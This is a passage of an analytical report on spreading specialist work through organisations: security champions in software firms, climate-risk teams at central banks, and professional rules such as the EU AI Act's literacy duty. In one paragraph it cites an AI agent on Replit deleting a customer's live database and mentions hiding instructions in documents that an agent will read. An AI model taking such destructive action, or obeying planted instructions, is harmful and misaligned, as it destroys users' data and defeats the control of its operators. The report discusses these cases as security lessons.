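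Weir and colleagues recommend building as large a group of champions as possible, because companies with more security staff, including champions, tend to carry out more security activities. The table gives only weak support for that advice, because companies with more developers also carry out more activities and have more of every kind of staff. If champions helped mainly by giving each developer an expert close by, companies with fewer developers per member of security staff should carry out more activities. When champions were counted as security staff, those companies carried out slightly fewer. Big companies may spread their security staff thinly and still have the money to carry out more activities.

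Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 6 security people to 60 is associated with about the same rise in activity as going from 60 to 600. Even if champions do cause the rise, the first few dozen would raise activity far more than the next few dozen.

The same records show that developers have done more security work themselves since about 2017 and that central teams have also done more for developers, a more useful finding for anyone setting a budget. Weir and colleagues had expected central teams to do less for developers as developers took on more. Central teams' work for management has grown as well. Between 2015–16 and 2019–20, the share of companies with a board to review security standards rose from 27% to 52%, and the share that drew up standard security terms for suppliers' contracts rose by 25 points, to 37%. Central teams did a little less of some hands-on work, such as reviewing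 code when the chance arose.

BSIMM admits only companies that have a central security team, so every champion in the data worked at a company that also had specialists. The correlations can therefore offer some evidence about adding champions to a dedicated team, but none about replacing the team with them.

Weir and colleagues suggest that champions should now do most of the technical work, such as penetration testing, while central staff move to negotiating, training and setting standards. This would make technical skills available to more teams. But a part-time champion gets less practice at finding difficult flaws than a full-time tester, and if the central team loses its own technical skills, nobody can tell whether the champions are missing flaws.

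Champion networks are also less stable than central teams. Among the 70 companies that BSIMM assessed more than once, many started a network between assessments and some dropped one. All still had a central team when reassessed, but BSIMM only assessed companies that had one. The share of companies that BSIMM credited with creating or expanding a network fell from 51% in 2012 to 42% in 2020. Some established networks may no longer have needed an effort to expand them, since volunteers had begun to come forward. Newer participants also tended to have less advanced programmes. By 2023, 80 of the 130 participants had champions, and those 80 had a median of 40 champions.

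### Do firms with champions score 25% higher?

The BSIMM14 report makes the best-known claim for champions. The 80 firms that had them scored on average 25% higher than the 50 that did not, a difference of 13 activities. The report's summary says that the decision to run a champion programme has a "measurable impact" on scores, and Freeman (2023) repeats those words in *BSIMM14*, a post on Black Duck's website. But Black Duck concedes in an appendix to the report that "we don't have enough data to say which is the cause".

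Part of the difference is circular. Three of the 126 activities in BSIMM14 are creating or expanding a champion group, training its members, and identifying new ones, so a firm can earn up to three points just for having and supporting champions. At least ten of the 13 points remain to be explained.

The age of a firm's security programme could explain much of the rest. BSIMM14 includes 49 firms that had at least two assessments, on average 33.5 months apart. Their scores rose by an average of 13.1 activities between the first and the second, almost exactly the same as the gap between firms with and without champions. Older programmes are more likely to have champions. Of the firms with repeat assessments, 78% had them, compared with 52% of firms assessed for the first time. A firm that has worked on security for three years longer would probably score higher whether or not it had champions.

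Champions may still have caused some of the improvement. Over the same 33.5 months, the number of those 49 firms that earned credit for creating or expanding a champion group rose from 13 to 37. But the data cannot separate the effect of champions from that of time, money and a management that cares about security. The report also does not adjust the 25% for firm size.

Firms with champions were also about 40% more likely to run awareness courses for their developers and about 50% more likely to offer them training on demand. Champions might ask for such courses or help to run them. Equally, a security director who can persuade the company to pay for courses can probably persuade it to pay for champions.

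Whatever the cause, a higher score does not necessarily mean safer software. Assessors check that a firm carries out an activity widely, consistently and thoroughly enough. But a firm gets the same credit for reviewing its code whether the reviews catch most of the serious flaws or only a few, and it loses no points if attackers break in.

Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), which covers 111 organisations, does not include the claim in its headline findings, which concern AI, government rules, the security of suppliers' software, and training. Black Duck (2026) announced a 29% increase in the number of organisations that give developers expert help through open chat channels, and said that short lessons at the moment of need are replacing multi-day courses. A developer who can get an answer from a specialist within minutes has less need of a champion for simple questions, but still has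 to realise that there is a question to ask. The code-review survey suggests that many do not.

Basic awareness training became less common for years before a recent recovery. All the firms in the first BSIMM gave it in 2008, though there were only nine of them. By the fifteenth edition, 51.2% of firms did, according to an announcement on PR Newswire.

### Champions without support

Studies of single companies give a better idea of why a network succeeds or fails. In *Security Champions Without Support* (2023), Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues followed five development teams at a large e-commerce company that had appointed champions. They graded each team's practices with a standard OWASP scheme and held 15 interviews with champions and developers.

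The teams' practices varied widely, and the champions differed in how much they knew about security and how committed they were. They agreed that neither the company's security experts nor its managers gave them enough support. Although all five teams had a champion, the chance of a champion finding a serious flaw must have differed a great deal between teams. The study had no team without a champion for comparison, so it cannot show whether weak champions were better than none.

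Visma is a more favourable case, because the company had chosen to build security into its teams' routines. Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes, Aalvik and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, surveyed 73 of its champions and carried out 11 interviews. Even there, they found problems with introducing champions to the role, training them and keeping them in touch. Volunteers and appointees described different motives and tasks, which can make it hard for a central team to know what any given champion is checking.

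cryptovision's slides list similar obstacles from other research. Champions lack time and have conflicting duties, managers offer little guidance, and some companies have no security goals for a champion to work towards. Champions in different teams may also have no way to talk to each other, so each of them solves the same problem alone.

OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes how these obstacles affect a network over time. One company gave people the title but no training, time or budget, mainly to show progress to stakeholders. Another ran courses and handed out certificates, but its developers were already overworked and nobody measured results, so participation faded. A third had keen champions but lost momentum when they left, because it had no process for replacing them.

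The fourth company succeeded. It chose champions for their interest, offered training at several levels and had them build security tools. It counted the threat models they produced and the flaws that people inside and outside the company found. The network survived staff turnover because its way of working did not depend on particular people. OWASP does not name the companies or give their figures, and it promotes champion programmes, so its accounts are more illustration than evidence. Practitioners still disagree about whether the idea works. OWASP (2026) scheduled a conference session in June for people who doubted that their own programmes were worth keeping, to be led by a former champion and a security engineer who had seen some programmes fail and others succeed.

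Management support can fade even after a breach. In the survey by Ryan and colleagues, more than half of the developers whose code had been breached reported lasting improvements in security practice. About a quarter of the individuals and teams made no improvements, and the rest abandoned theirs within a few months. A champion can remind a team of the breach but cannot make its manager set aside time to prevent another.

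### Nobody in these studies counted breaches

The BSIMM analyses and both case studies measured practices or opinions, and none compared the number of vulnerabilities or break-ins in teams with and without champions. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues describe knowledge of champions' effectiveness as limited.

The evidence on training is no better. Ryan and colleagues found no studies of how secure-coding training affects the security of software. Many academics still believe that such training does not make code safer. Ryan and colleagues think this view rests on analysis that is too coarse, and that it conflicts with their lead author's long experience as a developer. Much of the training is poor or rare. About 60% of the 962 developers in their survey had never been offered any, and only 36 described training that was both relevant and at least monthly. Disappointing results from an annual video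 would be weak evidence about champions who get regular practice.

Some evidence links earlier security investment with fewer breaches, but it is not about champions. *Infiltrating Security into Development*, by Weir, Migues and colleagues, cites research by Kwon and Johnson on healthcare organisations, including one study of 2,386 of them. Organisations that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures afterwards than those that invested in response to one. This supports early work on security but does not show who should do it.

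A company with 60 teams could run a better test of champions by introducing them in 20 teams at a time, in random order. Outside testers who did not know which teams had champions could then look for serious flaws in the finished products. Counting the flaws that each team reports would be misleading, because a good champion finds more of them and would make the team look worse.

Until someone runs such a test, the case for champions rests mainly on reasoning about how they would help. Developers often overlook security unless prompted, and central staff cannot attend every planning meeting, but a colleague with some training can. This reasoning is plausible enough to justify trying a network where a central team already exists, but not to justify cutting the central team to pay for one.

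### What carries over to AI

Part-timers can take on security work more easily than most AI safety work, because many security flaws are familiar. An injection flaw, for example, has a standard cause and a standard remedy. A champion can learn to recognise it in an afternoon, and a scanner can search the whole codebase for it overnight. After a fix, an automated test can check that the flaw has not returned.

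When a triage tool gives some patients with chest pain a level 3 instead of the level 2 they need, there is no faulty line of code for a scanner to find. It may only become clear that a particular 3 was a mistake days later, when the patient has been diagnosed. Suppose the tool makes this mistake with one chest-pain patient in 50, and a nurse champion sees five chest-pain patients a week. The nurse will see one of these mistakes every ten weeks on average, and may never hear what happened to that patient. An analyst with the whole department's records could find the pattern much sooner.

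Security also has hard cases, so the difference is one of degree. Developers told Braz and Bacchelli that some flaws appear only when the program runs, or when two distant parts of the code interact. AI is creating more hard cases. Black Duck warns that code written by a language model can look professional and still contain logic errors that scanners were not built to detect. AI assistants also help each developer write more code, so the champion has more to check and fewer obvious signs of careless work.

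Software champions also have the advantage that their own team can usually fix what they find, whereas the nurse cannot change the vendor's model. A hospital can change how staff use the tool, press the vendor for a fix, or stop using it, but someone with more authority than the champion has to make each of those decisions. Quick access to that person therefore matters even more in a hospital than in a software company.

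The champion model transfers best to AI security, where many of the flaws are already familiar. Someone might hide instructions in a document that an AI agent will read, or a developer might give an agent access to records it does not need. A champion with ordinary security training would probably have objected to the access that let an agent on Replit delete a customer's live database. Companies are handling AI largely through their existing security programmes. Black Duck finds that leading firms apply familiar controls, such as design reviews and risk assessments, to development with AI. Among the firms in BSIMM16, 12% more than before were using risk rankings to decide where code written by a language model is safe to deploy. Security champions at such firms will probably do some of this work. Some companies, including Microsoft, have also appointed separate champions for responsible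 AI.

For other AI failures, a champion can still do the work that requires being on the ward. A nurse can notice that colleagues have stopped questioning the tool, or that a vendor's update has changed what it recommends, and report it the same day. But because there are few known patterns to teach and no scanner to do the routine checking, specialists have to do more of the testing than in software security. None of the companies in the BSIMM records has relied on champions alone, as a hospital would if it appointed an AI champion on every ward and hired nobody to test the tools.

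## Climate risk in central banks

Few people at a software company object to making software secure, but some politicians and economists think central banks should not work on climate risk at all. This has made it harder for central banks to spread that work across their departments. Their record therefore helps show whether a shared duty lasts after powerful people stop supporting it.

### Why climate became a central bank's business

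Central banks try to keep prices and the financial system stable, and many also supervise banks and insurers. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) describes two ways climate change can disrupt this work. Physical risk comes from the weather. A flood, for example, can leave a family unable to repay its mortgage and lower the value of the house that secures the loan. Transition risk comes from the move away from fossil fuels. For example, a new carbon price can reduce a power station's value below the amount a bank lent against it.

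The Dutch central bank estimated in 2017 that insurers' climate-related claims might be 25% to 131% higher in 2085 than in 2016. The French supervisor found that transition risk affected about 10% of French insurers' portfolios, or €250 billion.

Climate losses fall into categories that supervisors already watch. A loss on a flooded home's mortgage is a credit loss, a fall in the price of an oil company's bonds is a market loss, and a storm that shuts a bank's data centre causes an operational loss. A different department handles each category, so a climate team working alone would miss most of the relevant decisions. An AI safety team in a hospital has the same problem.

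### Networks, hubs and dedicated units

Besides the dedicated unit and the hub and spoke, the NGFS guide describes an internal network, in which staff from different departments keep their usual jobs but share information and coordinate their climate work. The Central Bank of Malaysia had a network of about 30 people from 17 departments, including the one that runs its buildings. The network at the Monetary Authority of Singapore answered to a committee chaired by the authority's head, and the one at the Bank of Italy answered to the bank's board.

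Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, connected more than 30 experts through a central hub. Morocco's central bank created a dedicated unit in 2019 to study climate risks, propose remedies and coordinate a plan for the whole financial sector.

An institution may well use more than one of these over time. NGFS expects some to start with a dedicated unit and build a network around it, and others to do the reverse. The Bank of England had worked on climate for three years before it set up a hub. The guide also suggests training the unit or network first, so its members can teach colleagues, and giving all staff some basic knowledge.

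A network reaches many departments cheaply but may have no full-time climate staff. When something urgent happens, its members go back to their main jobs.

### Organising came first, binding rules later

NGFS's *Progress report on the Guide for Supervisors* (2021) is based on 50 responses to a survey in early 2021, less than a year after the guide appeared. Of the supervisors who answered, 94% had made progress since 2019 on a climate strategy, an internal organisation and resources, and 83% had written, or were writing, expectations of how banks should manage climate risk. In addition, 78% had brought climate into supervision in some form, and many of them had asked banks about their exposure.

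Supervisors had made less progress with formal, binding tools, such as requiring a bank to hold more capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Most had work on these tools under way or planned, according to the report, which gives no comparable percentage for them.

The 94% figure is probably too high. Respondents graded themselves, and they belong to a voluntary group of institutions that had already decided climate mattered. About 30% of the supervisors in the network did not reply, and if none of them had made progress, the figure would fall to roughly two-thirds. Of those that did respond, 52% had no formal definition of climate risk, so many institutions must have organised the work before deciding exactly what it covered.

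It isn't surprising that binding tools came last. A small team can write expectations by adapting what other supervisors have published, but to justify a capital requirement, it needs evidence that one kind of loan is riskier than another. NGFS found that the data were limited, the methods were new and there was only weak evidence of a difference in risk between green and other assets. Producing such evidence takes deep expertise, which many supervisors lacked. In the survey, they reported that they had few or no full-time climate staff and that the people doing the work also had other duties.

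The same may happen in an organisation that appoints AI contacts in every department. Job titles and strategy documents can appear within months, but decisions that cost somebody money come later because they need people who can defend them.

Few central banks seem to have chosen a dedicated unit. In the 2024 risk management benchmarks from Central Banking, a trade publication, four of 33 central banks (12%) had a special unit for climate risk. The share was 9% the year before, but the sample had changed, and in a group of 33 the difference is one bank. The low figure is consistent with the 2021 survey, because a central bank with a network or part-time contacts would count as organised in that survey even though it has no dedicated unit.

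### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) set up a climate change centre in 2021 to connect work that several departments had already begun. Finextra reported at the time that the centre would have about ten staff. The ECB employs around 5,000 people, so that was about one specialist for every 500. The centre's first head, Irene Heemskerk, reported directly to the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, according to the ECB (2021).

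The ECB planned from the start to review the centre after three years, because it wanted climate to become part of its routine work. In January 2026 it announced that it had made climate and nature risks part of its day-to-day processes (ECB, 2026). Its economic projections now take account of policies such as the EU's new carbon market for fuels. It has also added climate considerations to its rules on collateral, the assets that banks pledge when they borrow from it.

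That announcement does not mention the centre. But Heemskerk was still running the centre in June 2025, after the date of its planned review. In November 2026 the ECB's *Economic Bulletin* included an article on the centre's role, *From recognition to integration* (Hutchinson, 2026).

The ECB has gone further than most supervisors in making banks act. It published a guide to climate and environmental risks in about 2020, then followed up with individual banks and issued binding decisions to some that fell short. By mid-2025 it was building climate into its regular review of each bank, which produces a score that helps set how much capital the bank must hold. A senior ECB supervisor, Patrick Amis, said climate had already influenced the scores in "a few cases", according to Insurance Journal's *ECB Amends Bank Capital Reviews to Reflect Extreme Weather Risks*. The same article says the ECB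 has fined banks with inadequate controls, but gives no names or amounts.

A fine or a higher capital requirement affects a bank's managers even if they don't care about the climate. Most supervisors in the 2021 survey had no comparable measure.

### Asking staff to share a conviction

Making climate everyone's job at the ECB also caused a quarrel about who should work there. At a staff meeting in February 2024, Frank Elderson, an executive board member who had chaired the NGFS, asked, "Why would we want to hire people who we have to reprogram?" He said he no longer wanted recruits who knew nothing about climate, even if they had graduated from the best universities.

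Employees complained on internal message boards, and some called Elderson's style authoritarian, according to Climate and Capital Media's *ECB senior manager to staff*. Daniel Gros, who directs an outside policy institute, said people who criticised the policy were soon accused of being anti-climate. Members of the European Parliament called for an inquiry into ideological bias. Lagarde stood by Elderson but said she valued diversity of thinking.

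Elderson's remarks can be read as an ordinary hiring requirement. A bank supervisor who does not understand flood risk will misjudge some mortgage lenders, as will one who does not understand interest rates. Climate and Capital Media mentions a survey in which staff broadly supported more work on climate. But the suggestion that people who disagreed should leave alarmed some of them.

A dedicated team of ten can be all volunteers who believe in the work. An institution that gives the work to 5,000 people will include sceptics, and it needs them to speak up because they are the most likely to notice a weak assumption in a climate model. If they keep quiet to protect their careers, more people will be looking at the risk, but there will be a smaller chance that any of them reports a mistake.

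The same could happen with AI safety. An engineer who thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated can still run a dangerous-capability test properly, and may be the first to point out flaws in its design. An employer can require the skill and check the work without asking what the engineer believes.

### The Bank of England

The Bank of England's work on climate risk began in 2014, when the UK environment ministry asked the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, for a report on how climate change would affect insurance. A very small team wrote the report with part-time help from insurance supervisors.

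The hub that followed began with four people and had doubled in size by 2020. Some spokes set up their own specialist groups, particularly in banking and insurance supervision. By 2021 nearly every directorate was routinely involved, and the Bank expected the central team to be twice its 2019 size by the end of that year.

The PRA also tried to assign responsibility for climate risk inside the firms it supervises. In 2019 it became the first regulator of its kind to publish expectations on climate risk, according to a letter from the Bank's governor to a parliamentary committee, Bailey (2026). These expectations require each bank and insurer to make a named senior manager responsible for climate risk. UK rules allow regulators to hold senior managers personally to account for the areas assigned to them, so a firm cannot easily avoid accountability by handing the duty to a committee. The NGFS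 guide is milder and suggests that firms nominate people to lead discussions with the supervisor.

Naming a manager only partly solves the problem of dilution, because the manager has a reason to ask questions but may have no staff who can answer them. Seven years on, the Bank of England (2026) reports that some firms have become better at handling climate risk, but progress has been uneven and all firms have more to do. The PRA issued longer and clearer expectations in 2025, partly because firms had asked for them. They focus on boards, which are expected to treat climate like any other financial or operational risk.

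Meanwhile the Bank's own climate work had shrunk. About once a year, the Treasury sends the Bank's policy committees remit letters setting out the government's priorities. In November 2023 it dropped climate change from those priorities. Green Alliance's *Why the Bank of England is wrong to cut support* (2024) reports that Bailey announced a cutback in climate work about three months later. Bailey told a House of Lords committee that the Bank had moved resources to operational and cyber risks after the change, according to Claeys, Poensgen and colleagues at the London School of Economics.

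A new government took office in 2024 and the remit letters again support work on climate, but it is less clear that the Bank's effort has recovered. Campaigners think it has not. Green Alliance's *Why climate and nature risk should be a Bank of England priority* (2025) describes a weaker commitment, and WWF UK's *Too Hot to Handle?* (2025) says that attention has waned, citing staff reports and the leadership's own statements. Former staff have made similar allegations. The Bank rejects them and says that climate remains part of its remits, according to BusinessGreen's *Bank of England insists climate risk still 'part of our remits'*. In a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore, unnamed insiders said the Bank was scaling back climate resilience work as part of a drive to cut operating costs by 8%.

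Both sides may be right, because a hub-and-spoke system can lose staff time without anyone closing it. Suppose a central bank has a hub of eight full-time staff and 60 contacts who each spend one day a week on climate. The contacts' time equals that of 12 full-time staff, for a total of 20. If their managers cut this to half a day, the total falls to 14. The bank has lost 30% of its climate labour, even though the hub is intact, every directorate is still involved and no post has been cut. A hospital with part-time AI contacts could lose capacity in the same way, and would notice only if it recorded their hours.

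The Bank has expanded its climate rules while cutting back its climate staff. In 2024, the year the cutback was announced, it stopped accepting as collateral any mortgages on homes with the two worst energy ratings. It also began to lend less against mortgages on other inefficient homes and on homes in flood-prone areas. It added subsidence in 2025, and in 2026 it started to include climate in its credit ratings of the banks that borrow from it. Bailey writes that climate measures now cover more than three-quarters of the collateral in the Bank's main lending operations, but also that the Bank must "balance resources" across all the risks it faces.

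### The Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In March it disbanded its internal climate committees. That June, Insurance Journal reported that Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had said climate was not "something that we are spending a lot of time and energy on".

A committee whose members have other jobs is easy to end because ending it doesn't require dismissing anyone or reallocating a budget. An internal network without full-time staff could disappear just as quickly in any country, so the episode reflects the Fed's position more than American politics alone. Congress has given the Fed no duty to consider the environment, which left supporters of the work with only the general argument that climate change can threaten banks.

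### Have the supervised banks changed?

Supervisors say that banks have become better at managing climate risk. Responsible US's *ECB Urges Banks To Fully Integrate Climate Risks* cites Elderson as saying that in 2019 fewer than a quarter of euro-area banks had considered how climate change and the loss of nature affected their risks. ESG Today's *ECB Says Banks are Getting Better at Managing Climate, Nature Risks* reports that he has since praised "significant strides" and a large increase in advanced practices, though banks do not yet apply these practices to every type of risk and exposure. Amis also describes sizeable progress and says that the ECB had to put extra pressure on a number of banks.

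This is moderately good evidence that banks have changed their procedures. The ECB examines banks' files and can compare them over several years. But it is judging its own policy, and some banks would have started measuring climate risk anyway, because investors asked about it or floods had cost them money.

Better procedures may not lead to different loans. The security studies had the same weakness, since they counted activities rather than break-ins. To show an effect on lending, a study would have to compare similar banks under strict and lenient supervision, measuring what they charge for a mortgage on a flood plain or how much they lend to companies with high emissions. Simply comparing a European bank with an American one would mislead. BNP Paribas is the largest underwriter of green bonds and loans and JPMorgan is the largest provider of fossil-fuel finance, but they also have different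 customers and face different politics.

Central banks publish many figures about their own emissions and investments, but these are a poor guide to whether supervision works because they don't measure how commercial banks treat borrowers. The emissions linked to the ECB's bond holdings fell again in 2025, but Carbon Pulse's *ECB climate report shows lower portfolio emissions, higher share of green bonds* (2026) attributes most of the fall to the ECB's shrinking balance sheet and less to cleaner companies and governments. The carbon intensity of one of the Bank of England's portfolios rose from 278 to 310 tonnes per £1 million of GDP in the year to February 2026 because the Bank held more bonds from countries with higher emissions.

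Binding requirements also remain unusual. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an updated guide was still proposing tools such as capital buffers to central banks.

### The charge of distraction

Critics say climate work takes central banks away from their real job. *Central Banks Double Down on Climate Regulation Despite Collapse of Green Finance* (2026), a guest post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, calls for a return to limited mandates, above all low inflation. The British party Reform UK would strip the Bank of England of climate "distractions". In reply, *Reform would strip BoE of "distractions" of climate-change work*, from the climate think tank ECIU, argues that foods hit by extreme weather, such as beef and coffee, account for around 40% of UK food price inflation.

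That reply shows that weather matters to inflation, but a central bank can respond to higher food prices without a climate hub. Specialists would be worth having if they helped the bank judge how long the rise will last or how often such rises will recur.

The critics have a good point that work on climate risk takes experts' time away from other problems. UK inflation had recently reached its highest level in 41 years when Bailey announced the cutback, and a cyberattack could stop payments tomorrow, whereas much of the damage from climate change lies decades away. The Bank's own estimates also give the critics some support. In a severe transition scenario, the main capital ratio of the banks that borrow from it would fall by about two percentage points, which is less than in its ordinary stress tests. But the Bank's scenarios leave out tipping points and disasters that strike together. Its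 staff also estimate that a sudden repricing of assets to reflect climate risk could move markets as much as recent episodes of financial stress.

Critics are also right that some of the analysis has been unreliable. The NGFS, which supplies climate scenarios to central banks, based the estimate of economic damage in its latest scenarios on a peer-reviewed 2024 study by Kotz and colleagues. The study implied much larger losses than earlier research, and was later retracted because of flaws in its method. The Bank of England, which had used those scenarios since 2025, has rerun its calculations with several other damage estimates. Most produce smaller losses on its government bonds, but the most pessimistic produce losses of a similar size.

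Pooling expertise gave small central banks scenarios they could never have built themselves, but the error spread because many institutions relied on the same source. Teaching more staff the basics of climate would hardly have helped, since finding the error took people who could examine the statistics in detail.

The argument that climate work exceeds a central bank's mandate is strongest when the bank would use its money to steer the economy. In 2021 the chair of a UK parliamentary committee said that the Bank of England had a "moral responsibility" to align its purchases of company bonds with the Paris climate agreement. That goes well beyond checking whether a lender can survive a flood. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, says that the government is responsible for climate policy and the Bank for dealing with the effects on inflation and financial stability. The ECB has a broader mandate,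 because EU law requires it to support the Union's general economic policies as long as this does not endanger stable prices.

### Form, law and politics

The three histories allow a rough test of what keeps such work going.

| Central bank | Organisation | Legal duty | Political support | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Central team working with departments | EU treaty | Strong from its president, disputed in the European Parliament | Climate affects some banks' capital reviews |
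| Bank of England | Hub and spoke | Partly in statute, partly in remit letters | Withdrawn in 2023, later restored | Resources cut, rules extended |
| Federal Reserve | Internal committees | None specific to climate | Hostile government from January 2025 | Committees disbanded |

The ECB and the Bank of England each had a small full-time climate team that worked with people in other departments. The Bank cut its resources for climate work while the ECB extended its work into capital reviews, so how the work was organised explains little of the difference between them.

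A legal duty seems to help, though it did not start the work. Article 11 of the EU treaty requires the ECB to build environmental protection into its policies, and it had been in force for more than a decade before the ECB opened its centre. It began to matter once the ECB had leaders who wanted to use it. Since then, staff have been able to cite it in response to political attacks. Asked about hostility from the Trump administration, Heemskerk replied that the ECB always goes back to its mandate. Every EU government would have to agree to change that mandate.

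The Bank of England allows a closer comparison, because two of its bodies have different legal duties on climate. The PRA must by statute consider the UK's net-zero target where it is relevant. The Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, has no such statutory duty and takes its direction on climate from a letter the Treasury sends each year. The Treasury dropped the reference to climate from that letter in 2023, and the Bank later moved resources away from climate work. The PRA's expectations of firms stayed in force and became more detailed in 2025. The comparison is loose, since Bailey described a cut across the Bank and the new expectations came after the change of government. But it fits the idea that a duty in statute is harder to drop than one in a letter that ministers rewrite every year.

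Political support had the fastest effect. The Bank announced its cutback within about three months of losing that support, and campaigners were still complaining of neglect a year after the letters changed back. Specialists who have moved to cyber risk do not return immediately, and given Reform UK's plans, people outside the Bank may hesitate to join a team that the next government could shrink.

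The ECB had both a strong legal duty and committed leaders, and the Fed had neither, so comparing them cannot separate the two influences, and the Bank of England is the only other case. The British case suggests that politics decides how many people work on climate risk, and that rules already in force can outlast a cut in staff. The Bank's collateral rules apply to every mortgage that a lender pledges, whether or not a climate contact has time to look at it, and the Bank would have to publish and explain a change to remove them.

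A hospital could protect its AI checks in a similar way, with a purchasing rule that no triage tool goes live without a test on the hospital's own patients. The rule would still apply after an enthusiastic director left. Someone would also have to keep the test up to date. The Bank found that its own methods needed such upkeep when the study behind its damage estimates was withdrawn.

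## Making a whole profession responsible

A hospital can require a test before any triage tool goes live, but that rule protects only the hospital's own patients. Nurses keep their licence, training and professional code when they change employers. A profession can therefore reach its members in thousands of workplaces, including those whose employers have never thought about AI.

### Six levers, tried first on climate

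Changing a profession's entry exam affects only what new members know. If members work for 40 years and the exam changes today, about half of them will still not have taken the new version in 20 years. Continuing education reaches these older members, though many schemes count hours attended and never check what anyone learned. Codes of conduct set general duties, such as competence and honesty, while technical standards specify what a particular piece of work must contain. If a member fails to meet either and somebody notices, the professional body can fine, suspend or expel them, and a client who suffers harm can sue.

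Accountants dealt with climate risk mainly through a technical standard, IFRS S2, which the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in June 2023. Companies that follow it must report their greenhouse gas emissions, the climate risks that could affect their finances, and how well their strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios. They must also explain how their board of directors makes sure it has the right skills. The standard binds companies only in countries that adopt it. Its advantage is that even readers who know little about climate can see when a report leaves out emissions.

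IFRS S2 grew out of voluntary recommendations by the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. In its last progress report, in 2023, the Task Force found that 58% of the companies it reviewed had made at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures for 2022, up from 18% for 2020. Only 4% had made all 11. Reporting can evidently spread fast, but a company can report its flood risk accurately without doing anything to reduce it.

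In 2017 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British profession's main body, issued a "risk alert" telling members to consider climate change in their advice, and it later offered them a course. In 2023 the institute and the University of Exeter published *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, which criticised models then common in finance for showing implausibly small losses from severe warming. The alert had told every actuary to think about climate, but it took a few specialists to see that the models were wrong. Central banks had a similar experience when one flawed study distorted their climate scenarios.

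In 2016 the Australian barrister Noel Hutley advised that company directors who ignore climate risk could be in breach of their duty of care, which gave every lawyer who advises a board a reason to raise the subject. The Law Society of England and Wales followed in 2023 with guidance on when climate matters to a solicitor's advice. It is unclear whether clients now get different advice, because legal advice is confidential and hard to study.

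### Europe's duty to support AI literacy

The broadest attempt to spread AI competence by law, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, covers all occupations. Since February 2025 it has applied to both the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The original article required them to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI for them, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *AI Literacy*. That would include both a triage nurse and a contractor who maintains the hospital's software. But the Commission did not expect employers to measure what their staff knew, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted, so it was hard to say what "sufficient" meant.

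In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the duty from companies and have governments encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament disagreed and voted 569 to 45 for a package of amendments that kept a duty on companies, according to its summary of the vote. The final text, published in July 2026, is a compromise that closely follows the Parliament's wording, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

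National authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy. The weaker wording took effect about a week earlier, so they could never enforce the stronger version.

The new version demands little of employers, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy*. They need no standard course, certificate or AI officer. The regulator suggests training in stages, from basic understanding to the technical, legal or ethical matters each role involves. A hospital could probably comply with much less than a course on how its own triage tool fails, although the law requires it to consider the context and the people affected.

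Liability may matter more than enforcement. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that poor AI literacy can breach the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed, and advises employers to keep records of their training. The Commission has also said that people harmed by a failure to comply can already bring private claims, according to the National Law Review. If a hospital expects a patient's lawyer to ask what its nurses learned about an AI tool, it has a reason to give them useful training.

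### Who does the work in organisations

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) began certifying "AI governance professionals" in 2024, although Article 4 does not require a qualified AI specialist. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam on how AI works, the laws that apply to it and how to manage its development and use. No law requires the certificate, so employers can hire people without it, whereas a hospital cannot hire an unlicensed surgeon. The exam tests knowledge more than practice, so passing it does not show that someone can design a test for a triage tool.

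IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance, as were over 85% of those that used AI. The functions involved include privacy, legal, security, IT, data governance, ethics, product development and audit. People in these functions have very different skills. A privacy lawyer can judge whether a hospital may put patient records into an AI tool but is unlikely to discover that the tool underestimates the seriousness of chest pain.

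In the same survey, 49% of respondents said that people in their organisation did not understand their AI governance obligations, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). In a separate, undated IAPP survey, 33% pointed to a lack of training and certification for AI governance staff, and 31% to a lack of qualified people. The IAPP produced the 2025 report with Credo AI. Both organisations have an interest in finding a shortage, because the IAPP sells training and certificates and Credo AI sells governance software.

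The data are also getting old. The IAPP surveyed more than 670 professionals in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024, according to Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance* (2025). Since then, the privacy teams that often take on AI governance seem to have shrunk. In the undated IAPP survey, 57% of privacy functions had gained responsibility for AI. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, reports that the median privacy team in its 2026 survey had five people, down from eight the year before. The two surveys asked different people, but if both are roughly right, privacy teams have taken on AI work while losing staff.

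### Codes for people who build software

A civil engineer who signs off an unsafe bridge can lose the licence to practise, but most software developers in the United States don't have a licence. The body that writes the country's engineering licence exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. That leaves codes of conduct, which are much weaker when developers who break them have no licence to lose.

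The best-known code is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Its 2018 revision calls for extraordinary care in identifying and reducing the risks of machine-learning systems. The ACM intends the code for all computing professionals, including non-members, but offers it as "aspirational guidance", according to Communications of the ACM. The society can expel members who ignore the code, but they can still write software.

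McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the ACM code of ethics changes decisions, in an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical problem, and said what they would do. The researchers told one group to consider the code, but its answers did not differ significantly from those of a control group.

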